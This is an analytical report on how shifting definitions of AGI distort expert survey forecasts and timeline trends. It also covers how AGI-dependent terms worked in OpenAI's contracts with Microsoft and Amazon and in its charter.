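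Bouchard's other, more extreme example came from a 2023 survey by the institute. The median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when people answered with a percentage, but 1 in 15 million when they answered in the form "1 in X" and saw examples of unlikely events, such as being struck by lightning. The researcher objected that this shows how badly people handle very small probabilities, which is a narrower problem than the effect of wording in general. The objection seems right, and it would be a mistake to expect answers about the date of AGI to differ by a factor of 750,000.

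Bouchard's stronger criticism was that the institute had mistakenly reported predicted vote shares as probabilities. The institute had announced that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress and a 28% chance of slow progress. The researcher at first defended calling the figures probabilities, as long as the report added the words "best matching". The corrected report and announcement say that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario.

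Suppose a panelist thinks rapid progress has a 20% chance. If it happens, she expects 80% of the panel to choose "rapid". If it doesn't, she expects 15% to choose it anyway. The average share she should expect to choose "rapid" is 28% (0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 15%), but the most likely share is 15%. She could reasonably give either answer, depending on how the institute scores it, and neither matches her 20% chance of rapid progress.

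Asking about votes lets the institute reward the panelists who predict them best, but the question is easy to misread. If even the institute's staff described the answers as probabilities, some panelists may well have given probabilities. The correction made the report match the question, but readers still can't tell what those panelists meant. The institute's 2026 question about AGI avoids this confusion by asking for a probability.

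## How changing definitions bias combined forecasts and trends

A combined forecast can move even if no forecaster changes their mind about AI progress. Suppose some people use "AGI" for a system that can do most office work, and others use it for one that can do everything a person can. The combined date depends on how many people use each definition. If some of them switch to the easier definition, the date moves earlier, and the chart looks the same as it would if people had become more optimistic about AI.

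### Beliefs and shares

Let w_k be the share of forecasters who use definition k, and let F_k(t) be the average probability they give to AGI, in that sense, arriving within t years. AI Impacts combines forecasts by averaging everyone's probabilities. A forecast made this way is a mixture:

F(t) = Σ w_k × F_k(t)

The change from one survey to the next then splits exactly into two parts:

ΔF = Σ (average w_k) × ΔF_k + Σ (average F_k) × Δw_k

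Δ is the change between the two surveys, and each average is over both. The first sum is the effect of changed beliefs, and the second is the effect of people moving from one definition to another. Demographers use the same method to work out how much of a change in a country's death rate comes from better health and how much from an ageing population.

As an example, take two groups of forecasters. One uses a low bar for AGI and has a median of 10 years, while the other uses a high bar and has a median of 40 years. Assume exponential waiting times, which means that the chance that AGI has still not arrived halves every 10 years for the first group and every 40 years for the second:

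F_low(t) = 1 − 2^(−t/10)

F_high(t) = 1 − 2^(−t/40)

If 30% of forecasters use the low bar, the combined forecast reaches 50% after about 25.6 years. If 60% use it, the forecast reaches 50% after about 16.1 years, nine and a half years earlier, although both groups believe what they did before. If the share then returns to 30%, the date moves back by the same amount, and forecasters seem to have become more pessimistic.

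Changes in beliefs and changes in shares can also move the combined forecast in opposite directions. In the last row of the table, the low-bar share doubles while both groups become more pessimistic and their medians rise by a fifth.

| | Low-bar share | Low-bar median | High-bar median | Combined median | Combined chance within 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First survey | 30% | 10 years | 40 years | 25.6 years | 43% |
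| Only the shares change | 60% | 10 years | 40 years | 16.1 years | 57% |
| Both groups also become more pessimistic | 60% | 12 years | 48 years | 19.3 years | 51% |

In that last case, the chance of AGI within 20 years rises by 8 percentage points, because the change in shares adds 13 points and the change in beliefs subtracts 5. It would be wrong to report this rise as experts expecting AGI sooner, since their beliefs moved in the opposite direction.

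Using the median respondent's answer instead of averaging probabilities could make the problem worse. If everyone using the low bar answered 10 years and everyone else answered 40, the median would fall from 40 years to 10 when the share using the low bar rose from 30% to 60%. Answers from real groups overlap, so the drop would be smaller.

The formula can show how many respondents would have to change definitions to move the forecast date by a given amount. It cannot correct a published forecast, because surveys rarely ask respondents how they understood the question, so nobody knows what share used each definition.

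### The 13-year fall

AI Impacts used the same definition of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) in its 2022 and 2023 surveys, yet the forecast date for a 50% chance of HLMI moved from 2060 to 2047. In both years, it also asked identically worded questions about 32 narrower tasks, such as folding laundry. Grace and colleagues report that the dates for these tasks moved only 1.0 year earlier on average, with 21 moving earlier and 11 moving later.

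The contrast might mean that researchers had changed their idea of HLMI, since "every task" leaves much more room for interpretation than "folding laundry". ChatGPT came out between the two surveys, and some respondents may have begun to picture an excellent chatbot instead of machines that can also do physical work such as pipe fitting.

However, the forecast dates for tasks had much less room to move earlier. In 2023, respondents gave all but six of the survey's 39 tasks at least a 50% chance of being feasible within ten years, and the forecast date for a task that is six years away can't move 13 years earlier.

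It is fairer to compare proportions. The forecast time to HLMI fell by 35%, from 37 years to 24. If the time to every task also fell by 35%, a task ten years away in 2022 would be 6.5 years away in 2023. Because the surveys were about 15 months apart, its forecast date would move about 2.3 years earlier. The date for a task five years away would move only six months earlier. The average move was 1.0 year, which is what a 35% fall would produce for tasks a little over six years away, so the small change is roughly what we would expect from a general rise in optimism.

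The year by which respondents gave HLMI a 10% chance also moved very little, from 2029 to 2027.

The forecasts for full automation of labor (FAOL) are better evidence that beliefs changed. The FAOL date moved 48 years earlier and the other forecast's date moved only 13, but both forecast times fell by 35%, with FAOL's going from about 142 years to 93. If reinterpretation caused both falls, it would be a coincidence that it shortened two differently worded forecasts by the same proportion. Respondents also gave earlier dates for all four specific occupations in the survey, and a job title such as "truck driver" leaves little room for reinterpretation.

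The mixture model can roughly estimate how much reinterpretation it would take to explain the HLMI result. If the median forecast is 10 years under the low-bar reading and 40 under the high-bar one, the share of researchers using the low-bar reading would have to rise from 6% to 34% to bring the combined median down from 37 years to 24. More than a quarter of researchers would have had to adopt the easier reading within 15 months. Those medians are invented, and other values would give a different answer, but this would be a large change for a definition whose wording stayed the same.

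A longer comparison is harder to reconcile with the view that only beliefs changed. AI Impacts had asked about 18 of the tasks in 2016. Forecasts for 15 of them have since moved later, while the HLMI date moved earlier, from 2061 to 2047. A short horizon could explain a smaller change in the task forecasts, but not a change in the opposite direction.

Some of the later dates were unavoidable because AI Impacts kept all the 2016 tasks in the survey, even those AI might already have done, and respondents could only give future dates. If people in 2016 had expected AI to do a task by 2021, the 2023 forecast for it had to be later. But this may not explain all 15 later dates. Researchers who thought AI was behind schedule on specific tasks, but would do every task sooner, must have either expected faster progress later on or changed their idea of "every task", and their answers don't show which.

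Most of the fall between 2022 and 2023 was probably a real change in expectations. The case for a real change is weaker for the whole period since 2016.

### Trends made from different questions

AI Impacts used a harder definition of "HLMI" than Müller and Bostrom did, surveyed different respondents and gave half of them a different question format. A chart of every survey result labelled "HLMI" would start with Müller and Bostrom's date of 2040 and continue with AI Impacts' dates of 2061, 2060 and 2047. Researchers would seem to have lost confidence in AI between 2012 and 2016 and then regained most of it.

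The 2040 date is also a median answer, whereas AI Impacts averages probability curves. A chart that started with Müller and Bostrom's mean instead would run from 2081 to 2061, 2060 and 2047. Experts can therefore appear to have lost confidence or to have grown steadily more optimistic, depending on whether the chart starts with the median or the mean of the same 170 replies.

A narrower comparison is more informative. The 29 respondents whom Müller and Bostrom drew from the most-cited authors in AI gave a median of 2050, about 37 years away. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, respondents who answered in the same format gave a median of 20 years, or about 2043. The median date moved earlier even though the new definition was harder to meet, so the change in definition can't explain the shift. Differences between the two groups of respondents might explain it, because the most-cited authors were older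 and more senior than the average academic.

Writers can also mix up the two definitions in text, not just in charts. In their summary, Sarma and colleagues correctly describe HLMI in the AI Impacts survey as machines outperforming humans at every task. In a later chapter, they discuss the 69-year gap between HLMI and FAOL from AI Impacts' 2023 survey, but they use Müller and Bostrom's definition of HLMI, machines that can "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human".

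Sarma and colleagues offer the gap as evidence that framing affects answers, but this slip makes it look more like evidence that people sensibly give later dates for harder targets. Machines that do every occupation better and more cheaply than people are a much harder target than machines that match a typical person in most professions, so a gap of several decades between the two would be reasonable. But the respondents were actually dating "every task" and "every occupation", which should arrive at about the same time.

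The report's chapter on definitions probably contributed to the error, since it gives only Müller and Bostrom's wording for HLMI and calls it common in expert surveys. Large language models wrote most of the text, and Sarma and colleagues say the drafts sometimes confused distinct concepts.

One person's forecasts can form a misleading trend too. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, now leads the AI Futures Project, which published the *AI 2027* scenario in April 2025. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* charts his median date for AGI since 2018, using statements about several different events:

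| When | What the statement was about | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Parity between human and machine intelligence | About 2070 |
| Early 2020 | HLMI | About 2050 |
| November 2020 | The "point of no return" | 2030 |
| November 2023 | AI able to automate 99% of fully remote jobs | 2027 |
| January 2026 | AI better than top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | December 2030 |

The first two dates are rough conversions from the chances Kokotajlo gave for 2040. The forecast falls most steeply, by 20 years in less than a year, when the target changes from HLMI to the point of no return, after which people can no longer change how things turn out. That point might come well before machines can do every task. Kokotajlo may also have changed his mind in 2020, when OpenAI released GPT-3, but we can't tell by how much from the two figures. The AI Futures Project at least quotes most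 of the original statements, so readers can see where the target changes.

News coverage of the same group confused different statistics. After the project released a new forecasting model in December 2025, The Guardian and other outlets reported that Kokotajlo had delayed his forecast. They compared 2027, which had been the single most likely year, with the model's output when every input was set to its median. The inputs also came from his colleague Eli Lifland, who expected slower progress than Kokotajlo did.

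When a forecast has a long tail of late dates, the most likely year usually comes before the median. With an exponential waiting time, the most likely year is always the first one, even if the median is 40 years away. The articles were right that Kokotajlo's forecast had moved later, since his median went from 2028 to December 2030, but they measured the change by comparing a most likely year with a median.

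### How much of the late-2026 spread is definition?

By late 2026, published forecasts for general AI ranged from 2027 to 2050, but the forecasters were not all predicting the same thing. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists six events that people might mean when they talk about AI timelines, from the development of a system with particular abilities to visible takeover by AI and the death of every human.

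The table compares five forecasts that name a target. Kanchwala (2026) reports Hassabis's forecast in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*. Top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) is the AI Futures Project's term for AI that is better than top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

| Forecaster | Made in | Target | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027, without a substantial deliberate slowdown |
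| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | TED-AI | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Shane Legg | November 2026 | Minimal AGI: what people can typically do | 65% before 2028 |
| Demis Hassabis | 2026 | The full range of human cognitive abilities | Within two to three years |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | April–May 2026 | 90th-percentile professionals, in every desk-based occupation | 50% by 2050, if a majority of the panel agrees before 2100 |

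Legg and Hassabis might agree completely about how fast AI is improving and still give different dates because they define general AI differently. Hassabis sets a much higher bar, and his date of 2028 or 2029 is a year or two later than Legg's.

Legg and the AI Futures Project both give roughly even odds or somewhat better before 2028, but they define general AI differently and may disagree about how fast AI will progress. An AI that outperforms top experts at virtually everything (TED-AI) would almost certainly also do what people can typically do (Minimal AGI), so anyone who gives TED-AI a 65% chance should give Minimal AGI at least that much, and probably more. Legg's 65% for Minimal AGI suggests that he would give TED-AI a lower chance, so he probably expects slower progress than the most confident members of the AI Futures Project do.

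Differing definitions are unlikely to explain the widest gap, which is between the AI Futures Project and the expert panel. The panel's target requires less ability, yet the Forecasting Research Institute's figures imply that the median expert gave it only about a 20% chance by 2039, while Lifland and colleagues give the harder target at least a 35% chance before 2028. The panel's other conditions, such as the majority vote, would have to cause a very long delay to explain the gap.

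Timing explains some of the difference. The panel answered before METR estimated, in autumn 2026, that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as it had historically, and that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the speed-up. Lifland and colleagues call that report the biggest single reason for their new dates. In August, even Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of the group, had given only even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. But if the panel's experts moved their date ten years earlier in response to the same news, they would still say 2040.

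People also disagree about when the same milestone will arrive. Mowshowitz had read the AI Futures Project's update and used its definition, but put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

The best way to separate the effect of definitions from that of beliefs is to compare several forecasts by the same people. In April 2025, Lifland gave a median of 2030 for a superhuman coder and 2031 for TED-AI. In January 2026, Kokotajlo gave December 2030 for TED-AI. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives late 2029 as his earlier date for an "automated coder", meaning AI good enough that an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. Changing the milestone moved each forecaster's date by about a year, but their dates for TED-AI differed from each other by three years in April 2025 and four years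 in January 2026.

This comes from only two people, who work together and both expect AI to speed up its own development. If an automated coder can quickly help build something much better, the dates for the two milestones will be close. Someone who doesn't expect this could put them decades apart.

In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) discusses the step from a superhuman AI researcher to TED-AI. The AI Futures Project treats that step as one more problem for AI research to solve, but many people with longer timelines think AI would first need data from other fields, which may be slow to collect. METR's report is about automating AI research, so it gives these people little reason to change their minds. Tadepalli finds such a bottleneck plausible but has not thought about it enough to take a firm position.

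A single percentage for "the share of the spread due to definitions" would be misleading. Moving from one definition to another may add one year to one forecaster's timeline and 20 to another's, and that difference is a disagreement about AI. The mixture formula does give a figure for the effect of changing shares, but that figure depends on how far apart forecasters think the milestones are.

Short summaries drop some of the distinctions forecasters draw. Tadepalli condenses the AI Futures Project's 35–65% chance of TED-AI before 2028 into a prediction of "superintelligence in 2027". Mowshowitz uses "superintelligence" for both TED-AI and a system that can only automate AI research.

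### Earlier dates under the same definition

Sarma and colleagues report that forecasts have moved earlier under several definitions, including HLMI, FAOL and transformative AI. This is a strong argument against the view that timelines have shortened only because definitions of AGI have become less demanding. On Metaculus, which has its own conditions for AGI, the median forecast fell from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026.

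In the mixture formula, this means that F_k has risen for each definition, so the sum for changed beliefs is positive however the shares have changed. Looser definitions may have exaggerated the fall in a combined forecast, but they did not cause all of it.

Forecasters may reinterpret a question even if its wording stays the same. Different forecasting methods are also not fully independent, because researchers, Metaculus users and the people who build forecasting models see the same new AI systems and read one another's work. Forecast dates have not moved earlier in every period. Between the 2016 and 2022 AI Impacts surveys, the date for full automation of labor (FAOL) moved 28 years later, while the date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) moved one year earlier. An index combining the two could have moved earlier or later, depending on the weight given to each.

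Forecasters still disagree when they share a definition. Epoch AI analysed a survey in which 421 volunteers predicted AI progress in 2025. Half expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030, and 90% by 2040. Epoch AI quotes AI Impacts' definition of HLMI, although the AI Futures Project has described the survey's target as covering only cognitive tasks.

If Epoch AI has the wording right, the volunteers and the researchers in AI Impacts' 2023 survey were forecasting the same event. The researchers' date was 2047, or about 2043 using the median year they gave for a 50% chance. The volunteers' date was 13 to 17 years earlier. AI progress between the surveys may explain some of that gap, but much of it probably comes from who answered. Most of the volunteers had heard about the survey through the newsletter or social media posts of its organizer, AI Digest, and three-quarters of all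 the volunteers thought there was more than a 10% chance that HLMI would have extremely bad outcomes.

The volunteers also disagreed among themselves, and a year of new evidence did not show which side was right. Those who expected HLMI by 2030 tended to predict higher benchmark scores for 2025 than those who expected it later, but the two groups were about equally accurate. Their mean accuracy scores for the AI research benchmarks were −0.014 and 0.059, on a leaderboard that runs from about −6 to 2 (p = 0.39).

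Epoch AI points out that people can expect rapid gains on benchmarks and still have long timelines if they doubt that benchmarks measure progress towards HLMI well. Lifland and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize who has argued for timelines of several decades, disagree about how well benchmarks measure this progress. They could accept the same definition of HLMI and the same forecast for next year's test scores and still be decades apart on when HLMI will arrive.

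The results outside the benchmarks don't clearly favour either view. The volunteers expected unusually fast progress but underestimated how much customers would pay for it. Their median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI by the end of 2025 was $16 billion, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion.

### Repairing the surveys

The simplest fix is to ask the same people the same question again, as the Forecasting Research Institute did with its question about AI's impact by 2040. Müller and Bostrom suggested repeating their questionnaire later, and worded its questions to make the answers comparable with those from earlier polls.

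Keeping a question unchanged also preserves its faults. An organisation that wants to improve the wording could give the old version to a random half of its respondents and the new version to the other half. The difference between the two groups' answers would estimate the effect of the wording, and researchers could use it to link the old results to the new ones. They should repeat the test occasionally, because the effect might change as AI improves.

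Surveys could also ask each person for separate dates for several definitions, such as AI that matches a typical office worker at most cognitive tasks, AI that beats experts at all of them, and machines that can do physical work too. Everyone would answer for every definition, so changes in a definition's popularity would no longer affect the results. Researchers could also see whether two people disagree about the definition, the pace of progress, or the time between milestones.

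Asking the same people about several definitions can also bias their answers. Respondents who have just given 2035 for one milestone may choose 2040 for the next simply because it seems a sensible distance away. Researchers could measure this effect by randomizing the order of the questions and asking some people about only one definition.

If an organisation still wants a single date, it can give each definition the same weight in every survey. In the earlier example, it might count low-bar and high-bar forecasts equally, though that choice is arbitrary. The combined median would then be about 18.6 years both before and after people switched definitions, and it would move only if beliefs changed.

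Questions about what a panel will say, such as the Forecasting Research Institute's question about three scenarios for 2030, need a different fix. In *explaining a subtle but important error in the leap survey*, titotal recommends asking directly how likely each level of progress is, with separate questions that the institute can score later. This would separate panelists' beliefs about AI from their beliefs about the rest of the panel. The institute maintained that any misunderstanding of the question did not affect its main findings.

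None of these methods fully shows what respondents take a phrase such as "every task" to mean. Anchoring vignettes, which are short descriptions of imaginary cases, might help. Health researchers use them because two people with the same condition may rate their health differently. Each person rates the imaginary patients as well as themselves, so the researchers can see who has the stricter standard.

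Researchers could describe two AI systems in a survey. The first does 92% of desk work better than most professionals but costs four times as much as a person. The second does all desk work cheaply but can't repair a sink. Respondents would say whether each system counts as AGI and then give a date for AGI. If 30% accepted the first system in one survey and 60% in the next, the researchers would have direct evidence that respondents' standard for AGI had fallen. They could also compare dates among people who gave the same verdicts.

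Vignettes would make a survey longer, but each respondent needs to see only some of them. AI Impacts asked each respondent about only four of its 39 tasks and still collected around 250 estimates for each task. A harder problem is that a system imagined in a 2026 vignette could be an ordinary product by 2028, and people may judge a system they use every day more harshly than one they have only read about.

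## Commitments that depended on AGI: OpenAI's charter and its Microsoft contract

OpenAI's contract with Microsoft limited Microsoft's rights once OpenAI built AGI. In its charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with a safety-conscious developer that came close to building AGI first. Either commitment, if triggered, could have cost one of the companies billions of dollars, so it mattered who would decide that AGI had arrived or was near, and how they would decide.

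OpenAI and Microsoft have never published the full contract. Outsiders know its terms only from the companies' own summaries and from press reports, which differ in reliability.

### "Pre-AGI" technologies

In July 2019, OpenAI announced that it intended to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" and that Microsoft would be its preferred partner for selling them. In *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) discusses this announcement alongside the charter's definition of AGI and points out that a contract needs a more concrete definition.

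Microsoft's licence did not cover AGI. OpenAI had promised that its nonprofit parent would govern any AGI it built. According to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), written by critics of the plans, this left open the possibility that OpenAI would not sell AGI if that was best for humanity. Microsoft would then have had no access to OpenAI's most valuable creation, and OpenAI's other investors might not have profited from it either.

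Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI. TechRepublic's *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance* attributes this power to OpenAI's board. An early declaration would have excluded OpenAI's newest technology from Microsoft's licence, so Microsoft benefited from delay and reportedly worried that OpenAI would declare AGI prematurely.

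Declaring AGI would have been risky for OpenAI too, because it would have started a dispute with Microsoft over a term that neither side could define precisely. Microsoft was OpenAI's main backer and had invested more than $13 billion since 2019. OpenAI may therefore have benefited more from threatening to declare AGI than from actually doing so.

### The $100 billion test

In December 2024 The Information reported that a 2023 agreement contained a much more specific test, which became known as "sufficient AGI". OpenAI would achieve AGI only when it had systems that could generate the maximum total profits its earliest investors, including Microsoft, could claim, which was about $100 billion. The Information based this on documents OpenAI had given investors, and Willison quotes TechCrunch's summary of the report. Neither company has published the test.

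The reported wording refers to an ability to generate profits, so OpenAI would not have had to earn the $100 billion first. But somebody would have had to forecast how much its systems could earn, and over what period. A system that could make $5 billion a year in profit would take 20 years to reach the total, and the wording doesn't make clear whether that would count.

The test makes sense as a business term. OpenAI had capped its investors' returns, and a test of this kind would let Microsoft keep its rights until the technology could earn enough to pay those investors in full.

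A $100 billion profit test works badly as a definition of general intelligence, because profits depend on prices and competition as well as ability. Suppose OpenAI builds a system that can do any office job. The system might earn $100 billion within a few years if nobody else has one, but if five rivals sell equally good systems, competition might keep OpenAI's profits close to zero and the system would fail the test. A very profitable advertising system could pass without being general. The charter's definition requires systems to be better than humans at most economically valuable work, but a company could earn $100 billion with systems that did only a tiny share of that work, since world output is more than $100 trillion a year.

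According to Wired's 2025 reporting on the clause, OpenAI's board could still declare AGI on its own under the charter's definition, even with the profit test in place, but "sufficient AGI" needed Microsoft's agreement, which Microsoft could not unreasonably withhold. If Wired is right, the test protected Microsoft less than The Information's report suggests, because OpenAI could have declared AGI without passing it.

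### A panel to check the declaration

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a type of company with a stated public purpose. OpenAI needed Microsoft's approval, and stood to lose as much as $10 billion if it did not finish by the end of the year, according to *OpenAI has an AGI problem*. This put Microsoft in a strong position to renegotiate.

OpenAI (2025) published the main terms in *The next chapter of the Microsoft–OpenAI partnership*. OpenAI would still declare AGI, but an independent expert panel would have to verify the declaration. A declaration could no longer end all of Microsoft's rights, because Microsoft kept its rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, including models built after AGI.

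A verified declaration would still have ended Microsoft's share of OpenAI's revenue. It would also have ended Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods, which otherwise ran through 2030. Microsoft's exclusive rights to OpenAI's intellectual property lasted only until AGI, as did the exclusive right of its cloud service, Azure, to offer OpenAI's models to software developers.

Microsoft stood to gain from a declaration in one respect. The new terms let it pursue AGI independently, but they limited the computing power it could use for its models if it used OpenAI's intellectual property before OpenAI declared AGI.

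OpenAI's summary uses different wording for when each of three terms ended. Microsoft's exclusivity lasted "until" AGI, the computing limits applied until someone *declared* AGI, and the revenue share lasted until the panel *verified* it. If OpenAI had declared AGI in January and the panel had agreed in June, a reader of the summary could not tell which month ended the exclusivity. The full contract may be clearer.

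OpenAI generally gained from an early declaration of AGI and Microsoft from a late one, but Microsoft's 27% stake in OpenAI reduced the conflict. If a declaration had saved OpenAI $1 billion in payments to Microsoft, Microsoft's net loss would have been roughly $730 million, because it owned 27% of the company that kept the money.

The panel could reject a premature declaration of AGI, but nothing in the published terms let it act before OpenAI made one. This protected Microsoft more than the public, because OpenAI could have avoided the panel's review by not declaring AGI.

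The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI* pointed out that the companies did not disclose who would be on the panel, what criteria it would use or what AGI meant. Altman and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, also gave no shared definition or timeline in a joint podcast.

Fortune reported that the panel would look for a system that can do most economically valuable *cognitive* tasks at least as well as a human, and described this as OpenAI's public definition. The charter doesn't contain the word "cognitive", and it requires systems to outperform humans. A panel that used Fortune's version might have verified AGI years before one that used the charter's.

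The public lost more from the October 2025 changes than Microsoft did. Not For Private Gain calls the end of nonprofit governance of AGI "a poignant loss". The nonprofit kept the power to block unsafe releases and appoint the new company's directors, but lost its special right to govern AGI. Declaring AGI would previously have removed the technology from commercial control, but after the changes it would mainly have affected how OpenAI and Microsoft divided the proceeds.

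### A date replaces the definition

On 27 February 2026, OpenAI (2026) and Microsoft said in a joint statement that the "contractual definition of AGI" and the process for deciding whether OpenAI had achieved it were unchanged. The statement did not give the definition but confirmed that one existed, although Altman had said two months earlier that "we never defined that".

In a CNBC interview the same day, *Amazon CEO Andy Jassy and OpenAI CEO Sam Altman* (2026), Altman acknowledged that the Microsoft deal had an AGI term. But he said that because AGI now seemed near, OpenAI was not making new deals that stop at AGI.

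Two months later OpenAI and Microsoft changed their deal too. OpenAI (2026) announced on 27 April that it would pay Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The percentage stayed the same, but the total was capped. Microsoft kept its licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but the licence was no longer exclusive, and OpenAI could sell all its products through any cloud provider.

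Willison took the phrase about technology progress to mean that the AGI clause no longer applied, and so did The Verge. The announcement, which Microsoft also published, does not mention AGI or explain what happened to Microsoft's research rights, which were due to end when AGI was reached or in 2030. Willison's reading is probably right, though, since Brockman told reporters in September that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract.

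A simplified example shows what each company gave up. Suppose OpenAI owed Microsoft $10 billion a year from the start of 2027, and ignore the new cap. The October announcement gave no end date for the revenue share other than the panel's verdict, so the totals would be:

| Panel verifies AGI at the end of | Total under the October 2025 terms | Total under the April 2026 terms |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | $10 billion | $40 billion |
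| 2030 | $40 billion | $40 billion |
| 2040 | $140 billion | $40 billion |

Compared with the October terms, the April terms favor Microsoft if AGI comes early and OpenAI if it comes late. Under the October terms, the panel's definition could have mattered as much as the technology, which gave both companies good reason to prefer a fixed date. Legg thinks his Minimal AGI will probably arrive before 2028, while the Forecasting Research Institute's experts give a median of 2050 for their version. In this example, verifying AGI in 2040 instead of 2027 would have cost OpenAI $130 billion.

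The next table summarises the contract at each stage. The February 2026 statement has no row because it changed nothing.

| Terms | Evidence | Who decided | What AGI would have changed | Who gained from an early declaration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | Announcement and press reports | OpenAI's board | Microsoft would lose rights to new technology, and the nonprofit would govern it | The nonprofit; possibly not OpenAI's investors |
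| 2023 | Press reports | OpenAI's board under the charter's definition; Microsoft had to agree that OpenAI had met the profit test | Probably the same, though one report made it depend on systems able to earn about $100 billion | OpenAI, though it could not pass the profit test without Microsoft's agreement |
| October 2025 | Published summary | OpenAI, then an expert panel | Microsoft would lose payments, exclusivity and research rights, but also its computing limits | Mainly OpenAI |
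| April 2026 | Published summary | Nobody | Apparently nothing | Neither |

Brockman's "Welcome to the AGI era" came on 3 September, more than four months after the April amendment. By then, declaring AGI could not end any payments, and no panel had to check the claim. The timing is still poor evidence that OpenAI waited until the claim was safe to make or planned to profit from the word. The October terms gave OpenAI a financial reason to declare AGI before the clause disappeared, and it had not yet released Astra when it gave up the clause.

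Informal remarks like Brockman's would have made a poor trigger for the contract anyway, because the speaker can take them back within days. *Sam Altman kinda-sorta-almost declares AGI* quotes Altman telling Forbes that "we basically have built AGI, or very close to it". A few days later he called this "a spiritual statement, not a literal one", and said that AGI still required many medium-sized breakthroughs.

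### Did Amazon's investment depend on AGI?

In February 2026 Amazon agreed to invest $50 billion in OpenAI. Two days before the announcement, Reuters' *Amazon's $50 billion OpenAI investment may depend on IPO or AGI* (2026) relayed a report from The Information, which cited people familiar with the talks. According to that report, Amazon would invest $15 billion upfront and another $35 billion if OpenAI reached an AGI milestone or pursued an initial public offering (IPO), but the companies were still negotiating these terms.

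The final agreement confirms only part of the report. OpenAI announced that the $35 billion would follow when "certain conditions" were met. Amazon's *Equity Commitment* (2026), the contract it filed with the US financial regulator, requires Amazon to buy the remaining shares if OpenAI prepares to go public. Amazon must also buy them if a "Mandatory Funding Event" occurs, but it blacked out the definition of that term, and the visible text doesn't mention AGI.

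Altman's remark about new deals does not show whether the hidden condition was AGI, though GeekWire took it as a sign that the condition was something else. Altman ruled out deals that stop when OpenAI reaches AGI, but in the reported arrangement, AGI would have released money to OpenAI.

Amazon has since paid the full $50 billion. It paid $13.7 billion in the second quarter and $21.3 billion after the end of June, according to *Amazon finishes paying out its $50B OpenAI investment* (2026), the e-commerce newsletter Shopifreaks' summary of a later filing. OpenAI had not gone public by then, but the payments do not show that it had met an AGI milestone. The contract allowed Amazon to buy the shares early at any time, and the hidden condition could have been something other than AGI, such as a revenue target.

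The report of an AGI condition in the Amazon deal is therefore unconfirmed and concerns draft terms, so it is not a reliable example of a working AGI trigger. If the condition did exist, it gave OpenAI another reason to declare AGI early. Between February and April 2026, a single declaration could have released Amazon's money and, once the panel agreed, ended the payments to Microsoft.

### The promise to stop competing

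OpenAI promised in its charter to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI before it did. It was worried that the last stage of AGI development would become a race that left too little time for safety precautions. OpenAI would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

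This trigger depends on a forecast, so OpenAI could not wait for AGI to arrive before judging whether the condition was met. The commitment also requires far more of OpenAI than the Microsoft clause did, because OpenAI might have to give up its lead, its planned products and much of its value to investors. The charter names nobody to decide whether another project qualifies, so in practice the decision is left to OpenAI, which has the most to lose.

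Counted from December 2026, the two-year period ends in December 2028. The table applies the example trigger to four current forecasts, none of which uses the charter's own definition of AGI.

| Definition | Forecast | Better-than-even chance that somebody succeeds by December 2028? |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal AGI: what people can typically do | Legg: 65% before 2028 | Yes |
| The full range of human cognitive abilities | Hassabis: within two to three years | Borderline |
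| TED-AI: better than top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | AI Futures Project: 35–65% before 2028 | Yes for some of its forecasters, and perhaps for all of them with the extra year |
| Better than 90th-percentile professionals in every desk-based occupation | Forecasting Research Institute's experts: about 20% by 2039 | No |

A less demanding definition of AGI makes the trigger easier to meet, but people who expect fast progress, such as the AI Futures Project's forecasters, may think a project can also meet a very demanding definition. A precise definition alone would therefore not settle whether OpenAI has to stop competing.

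These forecasts also cover success by anyone, whereas the charter's example is about one project. On Legg's figure of 65%, for a single rival to have an even chance, it would have to succeed in at least 77% of the cases in which somebody does (0.5 ÷ 0.65). His forecast covers only about half of the two-year period, so his figure for the whole period should be higher. If it were 85%, the rival would need to succeed in about 59% of those cases.

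That is possible if the leading companies are only months apart, because one company's success would make the others' likely too. But OpenAI would probably be about to succeed as well, and it would be hard to establish which company would build AGI "before we do".

The promise has practical force only if AGI means something that OpenAI has not yet built but a careful competitor probably will build within two years. If the definition is very low, the promise is obsolete. For example, if Brockman is right that AGI has arrived with Astra, no other project can build it before OpenAI does. A very high definition puts the promise off for decades.

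The requirement that the other project be safety-conscious may be easier to satisfy. In his CNBC interview, Altman said of Anthropic that "I mostly trust them as a company" and that he thought "they really do care about safety". He also said the two companies had differences, and his remarks don't establish that he considers Anthropic "value-aligned". But they would make it awkward for OpenAI to argue that no rival could qualify.

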